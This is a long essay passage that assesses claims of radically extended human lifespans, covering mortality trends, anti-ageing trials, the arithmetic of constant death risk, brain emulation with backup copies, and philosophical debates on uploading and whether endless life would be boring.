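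McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* gives reasons to think the obstacles are large. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in much of molecular biology, takes up to a week. Even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows, and biologists can't reliably predict whether a gene taken from a plant will work in it. One London laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its experiment. A computer model of a whole cell would let AI skip many experiments, but researchers would first have to do a great many to build it.

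The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks institutions and laws will constrain it more. Some readers of Amodei on the forum LessWrong expected faster progress. They saw no reason for AI to stop just above the level of the best humans, and thought that far more capable machines, with robots and vastly more computing power, would find ways round most of the bottlenecks. This is plausible for the search for treatments, where a cleverer researcher needs fewer experiments. It is less plausible for ageing trials in people, because following 80-year-olds for ten years takes ten years however intelligent the AI is.

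### Is a lifespan of 150 on trend?

The weakest step in Amodei's argument is the one from 75 to 150 years. Life expectancy rose in the twentieth century because medicine and sanitation moved deaths from early ages to later ones. Colchero and colleagues report no evidence that the rate of ageing slowed. Nearly all children in rich countries now survive, so most of that gain can't be repeated, and adding another 75 years to life expectancy would require either the 660-fold cut in death rates or slower ageing. Amodei accepts in a footnote that slowing ageing differs from curing disease, but trusts that scientists would find some way to continue a smooth trend.

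Life expectancy is rising more slowly than it used to. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) examined deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. It defines "radical" as a rise in life expectancy of three years per decade, far less than Amodei has in mind. Only South Korea and Hong Kong had large gains, and those were temporary. sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* reports Olshansky and colleagues' estimate that at most 15% of women and 5% of men will reach 100. Average life expectancy rose over the period while maximum lifespan stayed the same, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he had predicted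 the slowdown in 1990.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, reached a similar result by grouping people by year of birth. They used six methods to forecast death rates for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among those born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country had risen by 0.46 years with each year of birth. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The forecasts give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, 37 to 52% slower. Under these forecasts, people born in any year from 1939 to 2000 would live to less than 100 on average.

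Forecasts of this kind have been too pessimistic before, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they could check. Some methods did underestimate those lifespans, but by less than the slowdown they now predict. More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which are already on record. In Switzerland, even if death rates fall twice as fast as forecast, the gain in lifespan still drops from 0.52 years per year of birth to 0.32.

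Both studies extrapolate from medicine that treats diseases but not ageing itself. Olshansky and colleagues make an explicit exception for treatments that slow ageing. *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*, published on Fight Aging!, a site that campaigns for such treatments, argues that an industry working on the causes of ageing should do much better than one that treats its symptoms. It admits that no such therapy is yet in wide use. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) notes that many people in the 1960s also thought progress was over, shortly before deaths from heart disease began to fall. Longevity is still increasing in parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland.

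A breakthrough remains possible, but the past trend is no reason to expect one by a particular date. Amodei's figure of 150 is better read as a guess about treatments that slow ageing, and there is very little evidence for it in the twentieth century.

### Escape velocity

Medicine might not have to get people to 150 in one step. Longevity escape velocity is the point where medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year, so that people who keep up with treatment stop getting closer to death from old age. The highest national life expectancy has risen by about three months a year since the mid-1800s. Progress would have to be at least four times as fast, and old people would have to receive most of the benefit.

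Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing, did most to popularise the idea. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) supports the view that modest success in extending life could lead to advances far beyond what scientists expect. His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, aims to repair the damage of ageing periodically instead of preventing it. It lists seven kinds of damage: lost cells, cells that divide too much, senescent cells, mutations in the mitochondria that supply cells with energy, waste inside cells, waste between them, and stiffened tissue. This approach would let doctors repair damage without understanding every process that causes it.

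The treatments would have to keep improving. Suppose a person gains one unit of damage a year, and a treatment at 60 can repair half the kinds of damage. The total falls from 60 units to 30 and is back at 60 by age 90. A second dose then leaves 45 units, because the kinds it can't repair have been building up for 90 years. With a dose every 30 years, the total reaches 75 units by age 120 and 90 by age 150, so the treatment slows ageing without stopping it. If researchers instead halve the unrepairable share every 30 years, the total never goes above 60.

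The calculation assumes that no single kind of damage is both fatal and impossible to repair. It also favours the young, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left could wait much longer for the first good treatment than most 85-year-olds could.

In 2005, 28 scientists objected in the journal EMBO Reports that none of de Grey's proposed therapies had lengthened the life of any organism. Researchers have since lengthened the lives of mice by removing senescent cells, which makes one part of his programme more credible. But nobody has come close to doing all seven repairs in one animal.

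### How long it would take to know

A trial can detect a large effect on death rates fairly quickly if the participants are old. About five in every 100 people aged 80 die each year. If a drug halved that rate, researchers would need about 65 deaths to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and a trial of 1,000 people would probably reach that number within two years. At age 40, when deaths are rare, the same test would need 5,000 people and about seven years. *Biopharma Market Update* (2025), from the investment bank Stifel, puts the cost of a mortality trial in older patients at under $100 million for a drug that works.

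But halving the death rate adds only about eight years of life. To find out whether a drug has slowed ageing itself, researchers have to watch for most of a decade to see whether death rates among treated people keep doubling. Even if today's 50-year-olds started treatment now, nobody could prove that people can live to 150 until the 2120s. Amodei concedes that medicine might double the human lifespan within his five-to-ten-year timeframe without anyone knowing it yet.

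Amodei replies to worries about slow clinical trials by arguing that most take so long because most drugs barely work. Very effective ones move faster, he says, and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months. The comparison doesn't carry over well to drugs against ageing, since COVID-19 infections were common enough to reveal the vaccines' effect within months. Amodei also hopes that AI will develop animal tests, cell experiments or simulations that predict results in people, which he says matters especially for ageing drugs. Without them, "a few tries" at eight years each would take a generation.

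So AI might well invent an effective treatment within a decade of reaching the level Amodei describes, but proof that it works would come much later. Many people would probably take it before then, and some would take other treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.

### The evidence in late 2026

*Developing criteria for evaluation of geroprotectors* treats longer life as the most important test of an anti-ageing drug.

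According to the same paper, a longer life isn't always a better one, so other measures matter too. But no trial has yet shown that a treatment for ageing lengthens human life, and recent trials measured outcomes other than lifespan.

The most ambitious trial tests partial cellular reprogramming. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka and his colleagues found four genes that can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its identity and may form a tumour, so researchers now try to switch the genes on only briefly. The treatment, ER-100, comes from Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, and leaves out the gene most strongly linked to cancer. A disabled virus carries the other three into nerve cells at the back of the eye, and the genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic.

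The first patient had received the treatment by June 2026, when Ledford (2026) reported on the trial in *World-first*. The first results followed in October. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reports that the treatment appeared safe in three people with glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, and that two of them showed early signs of better vision. 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026) adds that the improvement appeared in visual field tests and an independent safety committee has let the company triple the dose for the next group.

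Two patients out of three is very weak evidence of a benefit, because scores on visual-field tests vary from day to day and people often improve with practice. The trial mainly tests safety. It will follow about 18 people for five years to look for cancer and other late effects, according to The News International's *Can aging be reversed?*. The eye is also small and fairly isolated. A treatment for the whole body would have to reach trillions of cells, and even a tiny risk of cancer in each could be unacceptable.

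Senolytics, drugs that kill senescent cells, have had mixed results. In a trial of 60 postmenopausal women, published in 2024, dasatinib and quercetin together did not reduce bone breakdown over 20 weeks, though a marker of bone formation rose briefly. An earlier senolytic, UBX0101, relieved arthritic knee pain no better than a placebo in a trial of 183 patients. These trials tested only a few drugs on specific conditions, so they don't show that removing senescent cells is useless, but the results in mice have not yet been reproduced in people.

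Ageing clocks could make trials much shorter if they worked. A clock combines many measurements, such as chemical marks on DNA, into an estimate of a person's "biological age". According to *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components*, that term still has no precise and generally accepted definition. The largest long trial of eating less in healthy people, CALERIE, assigned 220 adults either to cut their calories by a quarter for two years or to eat as usual. One clock, which estimates the pace of ageing, slowed by 2 to 3% in the dieting group, but two others showed no significant change. Clocks help to predict who will die sooner, but a drug could lower a clock's reading without delaying death, just as dye can hide grey hair without extending life.

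AI has already contributed to drugs for diseases of old age. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for rentosertib and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. In a trial with 71 patients in China, published in June 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety tests, and roughly four more years to get the trial result.

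## How long could a person live if ageing stopped?

If a treatment stopped ageing, people would still die from accidents, infections, violence and suicide, but their death rate would no longer double every eight years, the pattern Gompertz's law describes. If the rate stayed the same throughout life, we could use simple arithmetic to calculate the average lifespan from it.

### From a yearly risk to a lifespan

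If the annual death rate is always *h*, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − *h*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *h*)², and so on. The average number of years that a person begins is the sum 1 + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + …, which equals 1/*h*. Counting deaths in a town gives the same result. If seven of its 10,000 residents die each year and newcomers replace them, there is one death for about every 1,430 years that people spend living there.

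Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this formula to people whose bodies stay as healthy as they were in their early twenties. In rich countries, 0.05 to 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes. Bostrom uses 0.07%, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years of life.

Lifespans would vary widely around that average. About 7% of people would die within the first century and half within 990 years, while 3% would reach 5,000. Because the risk of death would not rise with age, a person of 1,000 would have the same remaining life expectancy as a person of 25. A couple would have an average of about 710 years together before one of them died.

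The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Annual death rate | Average remaining life | Half have died after | Chance of living 5,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 6,900 years | 61% |
| 0.05% | 2,000 years | 1,390 years | 8% |
| 0.07% | 1,430 years | 990 years | 3% |
| 0.08% | 1,250 years | 870 years | 2% |
| 0.17% | 590 years | 410 years | 0.02% |
| 0.25% | 400 years | 280 years | 0.0004% |

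Bostrom said in a November 2026 interview that 1,200 to 1,400 years may be "a quite conservative lower bound", according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*. He reasoned that superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. This is fair for everyday dangers, but the death rates of today's young adults come from years without a nuclear war or an engineered plague, so they leave out disasters that could kill most people at once.

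Suppose such a catastrophe adds 0.1% a year to everyone's risk of death. The total is then 0.17%, and the average falls to about 590 years. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but it isn't an extreme one. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, which works out at about 0.18% a year. Adding that to Bostrom's rate would give an average of only 400 years. (Ord's figure includes collapses that some people would survive, and he expects the risk to fall if humanity gets through this century.)

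People who don't age would have an unusually strong interest in world peace. With a 0.1% annual risk of dying in a catastrophe, their average lifespan would be 590 years. Preventing all catastrophes would raise it to 1,430 years, while preventing every ordinary accident and illness would raise it only to 1,000.

### When death is certain

A constant risk of death, however small, makes death certain in the end. If the annual risk is *h*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If eight billion people each had a 0.07% annual risk, fewer than one of them, on average, would still be alive after about 33,000 years, or about twice that long if the risk were halved.

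A person has some chance of living for ever only if their yearly risk of death keeps falling, fast enough that the risks add up to a finite total. If that total is *S*, the chance of never dying is about e^(−*S*), which is zero when *S* is infinite.

If a person's yearly risk of death starts at 0.07% and falls as 1/(1 + *t*/100)², where *t* is the number of years that have passed, it will be a quarter of its initial level after a century and a ninth after two. Over all time, the yearly risks add up to 0.07% × 100, or 7%, which leaves a 93% chance of never dying.

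The result is different if the risk falls slightly more slowly, as 1/(1 + *t*/100). The risk would be half its initial level after one century and a third after two, but the cumulative risk would grow without limit, so everyone would eventually die. Just over half of people would still be alive after a million years, and the number of survivors would shrink so slowly that the average lifespan would be infinite.

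The faster decline isn't absurd over a single century. American road deaths per mile driven fell by more than 90% between 1921 and 2021. But the improvement would have to continue for ever, and there is a limit to how well a human body can be protected. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, point out that a large enough random event can defeat any finite safety measure. They suggest storing copies of the person in more than one place.

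### Scan, model, run

That would require whole brain emulation, the brain-copying technology behind Hanson's ems. Making an emulation would take three steps.

The first is the scan, which destroys the brain. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software would then follow every neuron from slice to slice and mark its synapses, the junctions where one cell passes signals to another. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.

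The second step is to turn the wiring diagram into a model, with equations for how strongly each synapse acts and how each cell responds to signals. In the third step, a computer runs the model and connects it to a robotic or simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Anyone hoping to survive as a computer program would need an emulation of their brain rather than a simulation. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation would find the actual memory, or report that there wasn't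 one.

Modelling is harder than scanning, because the images show which cells connect but very little of the chemistry that determines how they behave. Researchers fill the gap by recording from living brains, but the most complete recordings so far capture only about 80% of the brain at once in zebrafish larvae and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Recording billions of cells inside a living person looks far out of reach, so engineers would have to work out each cell's behaviour from its structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. Even for *C. elegans*, whose wiring of roughly 300 neurons was published in 1986, computer models still reproduce only some of the worm's behaviour forty years later.

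### From fly to mouse to human

The fruit fly is the largest animal with a complete brain map. In 2024 an international consortium finished mapping the wiring of a female fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map so far. It has over 166,000 neurons, according to Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. Within days, programmers connected a simulation of it to the video game *Doom*.

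A more serious attempt came from Eon Systems, a startup whose chief executive announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the demonstration. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory cells in a model of about 140,000 neurons. It calculates how activity spreads through the network for 15 milliseconds, then reads a few output neurons that stand for commands such as "turn" or "groom". The virtual body carries out the command, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

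Eon Systems' simulated fly isn't an upload in the sense that matters for survival. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* notes that the virtual body already had programs for walking and grooming, so the brain model only had to select between them. A script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced a similar video. The company concedes that its staff chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. It also concedes that learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely missing, so the model is hardly the continuation of any particular fly.

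A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Simulations cover much more of the brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The researchers took the model's wiring from databases of typical cells and connections, so it contains no individual mouse's memories.

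Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That looks very optimistic. Even Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a hopeful account, estimates that mapping the brain alone would take about five years and $100 million. That is still far less than in 2023, when the Wellcome Trust expected the mapping to take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion.

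Researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of human brain at the necessary resolution, or 0.00007% of the whole. They have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified there. Mapping now costs roughly $100 per neuron in zebrafish larvae, and at that price mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. At the hoped-for price for the mouse, about $1.40 per neuron, it would cost $120 billion. The cost would then have to fall about another millionfold for ordinary people to afford a scan.

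Computing power is a smaller obstacle. An online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a human emulation would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second and one to three million gigabytes of memory. The hard part is storing that much data where the processors can reach it quickly.

Asimov Press and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both predict a human brain emulation within a few decades. The two forecasts aren't independent, since both draw on the work of Zanichelli and colleagues. Emulation could also arrive sooner than they predict. Fewer than 500 people work directly on it, so adding a few thousand capable AIs as researchers would multiply the effort several times. The AIs would still have to wait for experiments on living brains.

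### How many copies are enough

An emulation would run on a computer, which could also fail. Sandberg and Armstrong worked out how many copies would protect against this. Suppose each copy has a chance *μ* of being lost in a given year, and the owner quickly replaces lost copies from surviving ones. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all *N* in the same year is *μ* to the power *N*. With *μ* at 0.1%, the average time until every copy is lost is 1,000 years with one copy, a million with two and a billion with three.

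If a person kept a fixed number of copies of themselves, the risk of losing them all would stay constant, so the person would still die eventually. The number has to keep growing for the person to have a chance of surviving for ever, but Sandberg and Armstrong proved that it can grow extremely slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of time.

For example, a person might start with two copies and add another after 10 years, 100 years, 1,000 years and so on. The risk of total loss is about nine in a million over the first decade. Each later period is ten times as long as the one before but a thousand times safer per year, so it adds only a hundredth as much risk. The chance of ever losing everything is less than one in 100,000, and after a billion years the person would need only 11 copies.

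The general condition is that *N* grows as the logarithm of *t* to some base *a* between 1 and 1/*μ*. The chance of total loss in year *t* is then 1/*t* raised to a power greater than 1, so the chances for all years add up to a finite total. In the example, adding a copy each time *t* grows a thousandfold would narrowly fail, while adding copies slightly more often would work.

If safety also improves, the person needs even fewer copies. Under the slower decline described earlier, where the risk falls as 1/(1 + *t*/100) and everyone without a backup eventually dies, one backup would be enough. The chance of losing both copies in the same year falls as the square of the risk to each, and adds up to about one in 20,000 over all time.

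All of this depends on the copies failing independently, which is a very demanding assumption because a war, a software fault or a hostile AI could destroy them all together. Suppose only one loss in a hundred has a cause that affects every copy. With *μ* at 0.1%, that shared risk is 0.001% a year, so the person would live about 100,000 years on average, whether there were three copies or three million. If the copies were also exposed to the 0.1% annual catastrophe risk, the average would be less than 1,000 years, below Bostrom's figure for an ordinary body in a world without such catastrophes.

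Sandberg and Armstrong accept that shared risks would dominate in practice. Some of these come from the backup system itself, which might fail to detect a lost copy or replace it with a damaged one. Running several separate systems would reduce that danger but add complexity. Keeping copies far apart would help protect against wars and natural disasters, but a copy near another star would always be at least four years out of date, because signals take that long to arrive. Updates sent to distant copies could also spread the same fault to all of them.

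### Would the copy be the same person?

Restoring a backup would produce someone with the dead person's memories and character, but philosophers disagree about whether the dead person would have survived. David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides the question into whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of, though some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious. To support his view, he imagines surgeons replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did, so the patient's behaviour doesn't change. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade gradually while the patient sincerely insisted that nothing was different.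 Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain throughout.

The thought experiment assumes that a chip could reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. It also guarantees that the patient will report being conscious whether or not they are, so a sceptic can reject the report as evidence. But the sceptic then has to accept the uncomfortable idea that people could be completely wrong about whether they are seeing or feeling anything.

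Chalmers uses gradual replacement again to argue that the person survives. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. Replacing 1% surely doesn't turn him into somebody else, so he is still Dave after the first month, and the same is true of every later month. If so, the fully artificial Dave at the end is the same person as the original.

An argument built from many small steps can fail even when each step seems sound. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing all of them does. Dave may also disappear gradually. Chalmers replies that the brain already replaces much of its matter over the years, so anyone who makes this objection must explain why ordinary life isn't slowly killing us too.

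He then speeds up the process. If Dave survives replacement over years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. Instant replacement is only slightly faster than that, and it closely resembles scanning a brain, destroying it and starting a copy.

Another of his examples leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, the scanner makes the copy without harming Dave, who gets up from the table while a digital Dave wakes in the computer. The man who got up would naturally say that he is Dave and the other is a copy. If the digital Dave isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original would make the copy Dave. On this view, a scan that destroys the brain kills the patient and creates a digital twin.

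Chalmers can't decide between these two arguments. He leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan but says he would hesitate before having one. He is more confident that people would survive gradual replacement and would choose it for himself. But a critic can reverse his argument and say that if slow and instant replacement don't really differ, any reason to fear the instant kind is also a reason to fear the slow one.

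Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), offered a way out of the dispute. He imagined surgeons dividing a brain and putting each half in a new body, so that two people wake up with the patient's memories and character. They can't both be the patient, since they are two different people. Yet if only one half had survived, we would say that the patient had lived, and it seems strange to call a double success a death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is having the right psychological links, including memories, intentions and character, to someone in the future, whether or not that someone is the same person. A copy could have these links, so on Parfit's view being copied and destroyed would be about as good as ordinary survival.

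The original person may still be alive after being copied, and may not agree that the copy's survival counts as their own. In one of Parfit's examples, a machine makes a replica of him on Mars but damages his heart, so that he will die on Earth within days. He can talk to the replica, who will go home to Parfit's family and finish his book. Most people in that position would still be afraid of dying. Parfit thought this fear rests on a false belief that identity involves some deep fact beyond the psychological links. He may be right, but few people have managed to give up that belief.

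Backups raise the same problem. Someone might back up their mind on Monday night and die in a climbing fall on Tuesday. The copy would wake up on Wednesday with no memory of Tuesday. The family would have the climber back, but the climber who fell could not have looked forward to Wednesday, unless Parfit is right that being replaced by such a copy is about as good as surviving.

Gradual replacement doesn't avoid this, because even a person who had safely become digital over many years would depend on copying for backups. Someone who thinks a copy is another person should therefore expect to live only as long as the original system keeps running. On this view, the calculations with 11 copies show how long a line of very similar people might last.

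Philosophers are divided over whether a person would survive uploading, but more of them think not. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey about a related case, a "teletransporter" that destroys the traveller and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of the 931 professional philosophers surveyed, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. In the 2020 edition, which covered uploading itself, 27% chose survival and 54% death. Chalmers expects opinion to change once people have friends who have been through gradual replacement and seem perfectly normal. This is quite likely, but it would not prove that their friends had survived.

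### The end of the energy

Suppose copying works and counts as survival. The Sun will make the Earth too hot for life in roughly a billion years, and the last ordinary stars will burn out in about 100 trillion. A person would need a constant annual risk about a hundred billion times lower than Bostrom's 0.07% to have an even chance of living for 100 trillion years. Five copies that each had a 0.1% risk and failed independently would be more than enough. Accidents that affect every copy are therefore a much more urgent problem than the death of the stars.

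Once the stars are gone, a civilisation would have to live on whatever energy it had stored. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a finite store could support an infinite amount of thought. A colder mind would think more slowly but use less energy per thought. Suppose a mind has a billion thoughts, halves its temperature, has another billion, and continues in this way. Each batch takes half as much energy as the one before, so the total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) never exceeds twice the energy of the first batch, however many thoughts the mind has.

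Dyson noticed that a thinking mind would eventually overheat, because each time its temperature halves, it produces a quarter as much heat per second but can radiate only an eighth as much. He proposed that the mind hibernate, staying awake for a shrinking share of the time and cooling down while it slept. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could last for ever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

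Dyson assumed that the universe would keep expanding and cooling without limit. In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up, which makes his plan much harder. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman explained why in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000). Acceleration carries other galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. It also surrounds every observer with a horizon that gives off extremely faint radiation, which would stop anything from cooling to less than about 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Each thought would then need at least a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply could power only a finite number of thoughts.

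Krauss and Starkman argued that Dyson's plan would fail even if the universe's expansion weren't accelerating. A sleeping mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy the whole time the mind sleeps. According to quantum mechanics, a finite system also has separate energy levels, so it can't keep dividing its energy into ever smaller amounts. Dyson replied that this rules out endless life for digital minds but perhaps not for analogue ones, which store information in smoothly varying quantities. An emulation on anything like today's computers would be digital.

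Matter may not last either. Sandberg and Armstrong say the ultimate shared risk is that every material that can store information may decay, because no number of copies would protect against that. Experiments show that protons, which are part of every atom, last more than 10³⁴ years on average if they decay at all. If they do decay, every backup will eventually disappear, even if the expansion stops accelerating and Dyson is right about analogue minds.

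## Would a life without a fixed end be worth living?

Boredom might become a problem long before the last star dies. The best-known argument against very long lives implies that even 300 extra years could be too many, and a person whose annual death rate stayed at 0.07% would have about an 81% chance of living another 300 years.

### Elina Makropulos

The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would eventually become tedious. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir that stops ageing for 300 years. She took it at 42 and is now 342. Nothing interests her any more, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses a second dose and dies.

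Williams thought death was usually a misfortune because it stops people from getting what they want, though only some desires make it one. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *Woody Allen, P.D. James, and Bernard Williams walk into a philosophy book…*, illustrates this with a visit to the dentist. Someone with a cavity wants it filled, but doesn't want to go on living in order to have it filled. Williams called such desires conditional. The desire to finish a novel or to see one's children grow up can be a reason to stay alive, and Williams called these desires categorical. He thought a person with none left would have no reason to go on.

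He also set two conditions for wanting a future life. The person who lives it has to be me, and it has to offer something to the aims I have now.

If Elina's character stays the same, only a limited range of things can ever matter to her, and after 300 years all of them have happened. She loses her categorical desires and becomes bored. If her character changes enough for new things to matter, she may escape boredom, but her future life no longer serves the aims that made her want to live on. Either way, she had no good reason at 42 to want to live forever.

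Williams thought that any human being would end up in the same state as Elina, however kind the circumstances. He considered the objection that she was just unlucky, because she lived under a series of names and nobody else had taken the elixir, but he rejected it.

### Pleasures that come back

An obvious answer is that some pleasures never wear out. The American philosopher John Martin Fischer gave the best-known version in a 1994 paper, "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (Polish translation: Fischer (2016), *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*). He accepts that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A woman who is afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney to prove she can, feel deeply satisfied, and have no wish to climb it again. But someone who has eaten a wonderful meal or heard a beautiful piece of music usually wants another, though perhaps not right away. Fischer suspects that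 endless life seems dull partly because people forget about these repeatable pleasures.

He also thinks Williams set an unfair standard by asking for something that would be absorbing at every moment, forever. Nobody asks this of an ordinary life. A person who calls chess endlessly fascinating means that it reliably rewards attention, and wouldn't want to play it forever without a break. An endless life could mix friendship, work, sport and art. It could also be dull or painful at times, as many good lives are.

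Repeatable pleasures don't fully escape the dilemma, because the desire for most of them looks conditional. People want good dinners if they are going to be alive, but few would give dinner as their reason for staying alive. Fischer later argues, in *Life Is Good* in The Philosophers' Magazine, that a life can be worth choosing even without projects that give it meaning. He compares it to a long flight for a passenger who forgot to bring a novel and has only the crosswords in the airline's magazine. The passenger is bored, but looks forward to the meals and certainly wouldn't prefer the plane to explode. The comparison is persuasive for mild boredom, but Elina's boredom was much worse, and Fischer accepts that a life in which nothing gives any pleasure would not be worth choosing.

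An endless life might not run out of projects. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and who might never finish or grow tired of trying. This assumes she still sees a point in the work if machines can do it better. The supply of things to enjoy can also grow faster than anyone can use it up. Someone who reads one good novel a week would need about 192 years to finish a list of 10,000, but if writers produce more than 52 good novels a year, the list of unread ones will be longer by then than it was at the start.

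But Williams wrote about running out of *sorts* of things, and a reader might tire of novels in general long before running out of new ones to read. 1000-Word Philosophy suggests that forgetting could help. People who no longer remember a book can enjoy it afresh without any change of character. But someone who forgot everything each century would also lose their friendships, so this works only if forgetting stays partial, as it is now.

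Williams also had an answer to the scientist, arguing that people wholly absorbed in inquiry lose themselves in it, so they can consistently hope only that the inquiry continues, whoever carries it on. Fischer replies that this confuses what a person is thinking about with whose thoughts they are. An astronomer studying a galaxy may have stopped thinking about herself, but the experience is still hers, and she can look forward to having more of it.

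### Feeling bored and being a bored person

Everyone gets bored sometimes, and that alone doesn't make life not worth living. In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) distinguish situational boredom, which comes from particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, a lasting tendency to find things dull. Doing the same thing too often causes situational boredom, and doing something else usually cures it. Only habitual boredom could spoil an entire life, and it doesn't seem to come from having satisfied too many desires, since some people have it at 20 and others are still curious at 90. They conclude that Williams didn't argue persuasively that an immortal would have to be bored.

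I think this point is the most damaging one for his claim about fixed characters.

 

Williams needed to explain why a woman to whom everything has happened would find that nothing matters to her, and repetition alone doesn't explain it. But all the psychological evidence comes from people who have lived for about a century at most, and nobody knows whether a mind would slowly become habitually bored over three centuries. The philosopher A. G. Gorman takes a middle position, arguing that people with certain unusual psychological traits might enjoy living for ever, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

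### Changing slowly

Williams's other claim was that a person who avoids boredom by changing loses the reason for living on. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, reads this as a claim that someone who no longer had any of Elina's categorical desires would not be Elina. The usual reply is that people remain themselves through great changes in ordinary lives. A woman of 80 may have few of the interests she had at 15, but people still regard her as the same person. Mitchell-Yellin also cites experiments in which people judged whether someone was still the same person. Their answers depended more on moral traits than on any other feature of mind or body, so a change of interests may matter less than Williams supposed.

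In Fischer's reading of Williams, by contrast, Elina may well still exist after the change, but it is unclear how she could judge her new aims by her old ones, and so why she should have wanted that future.

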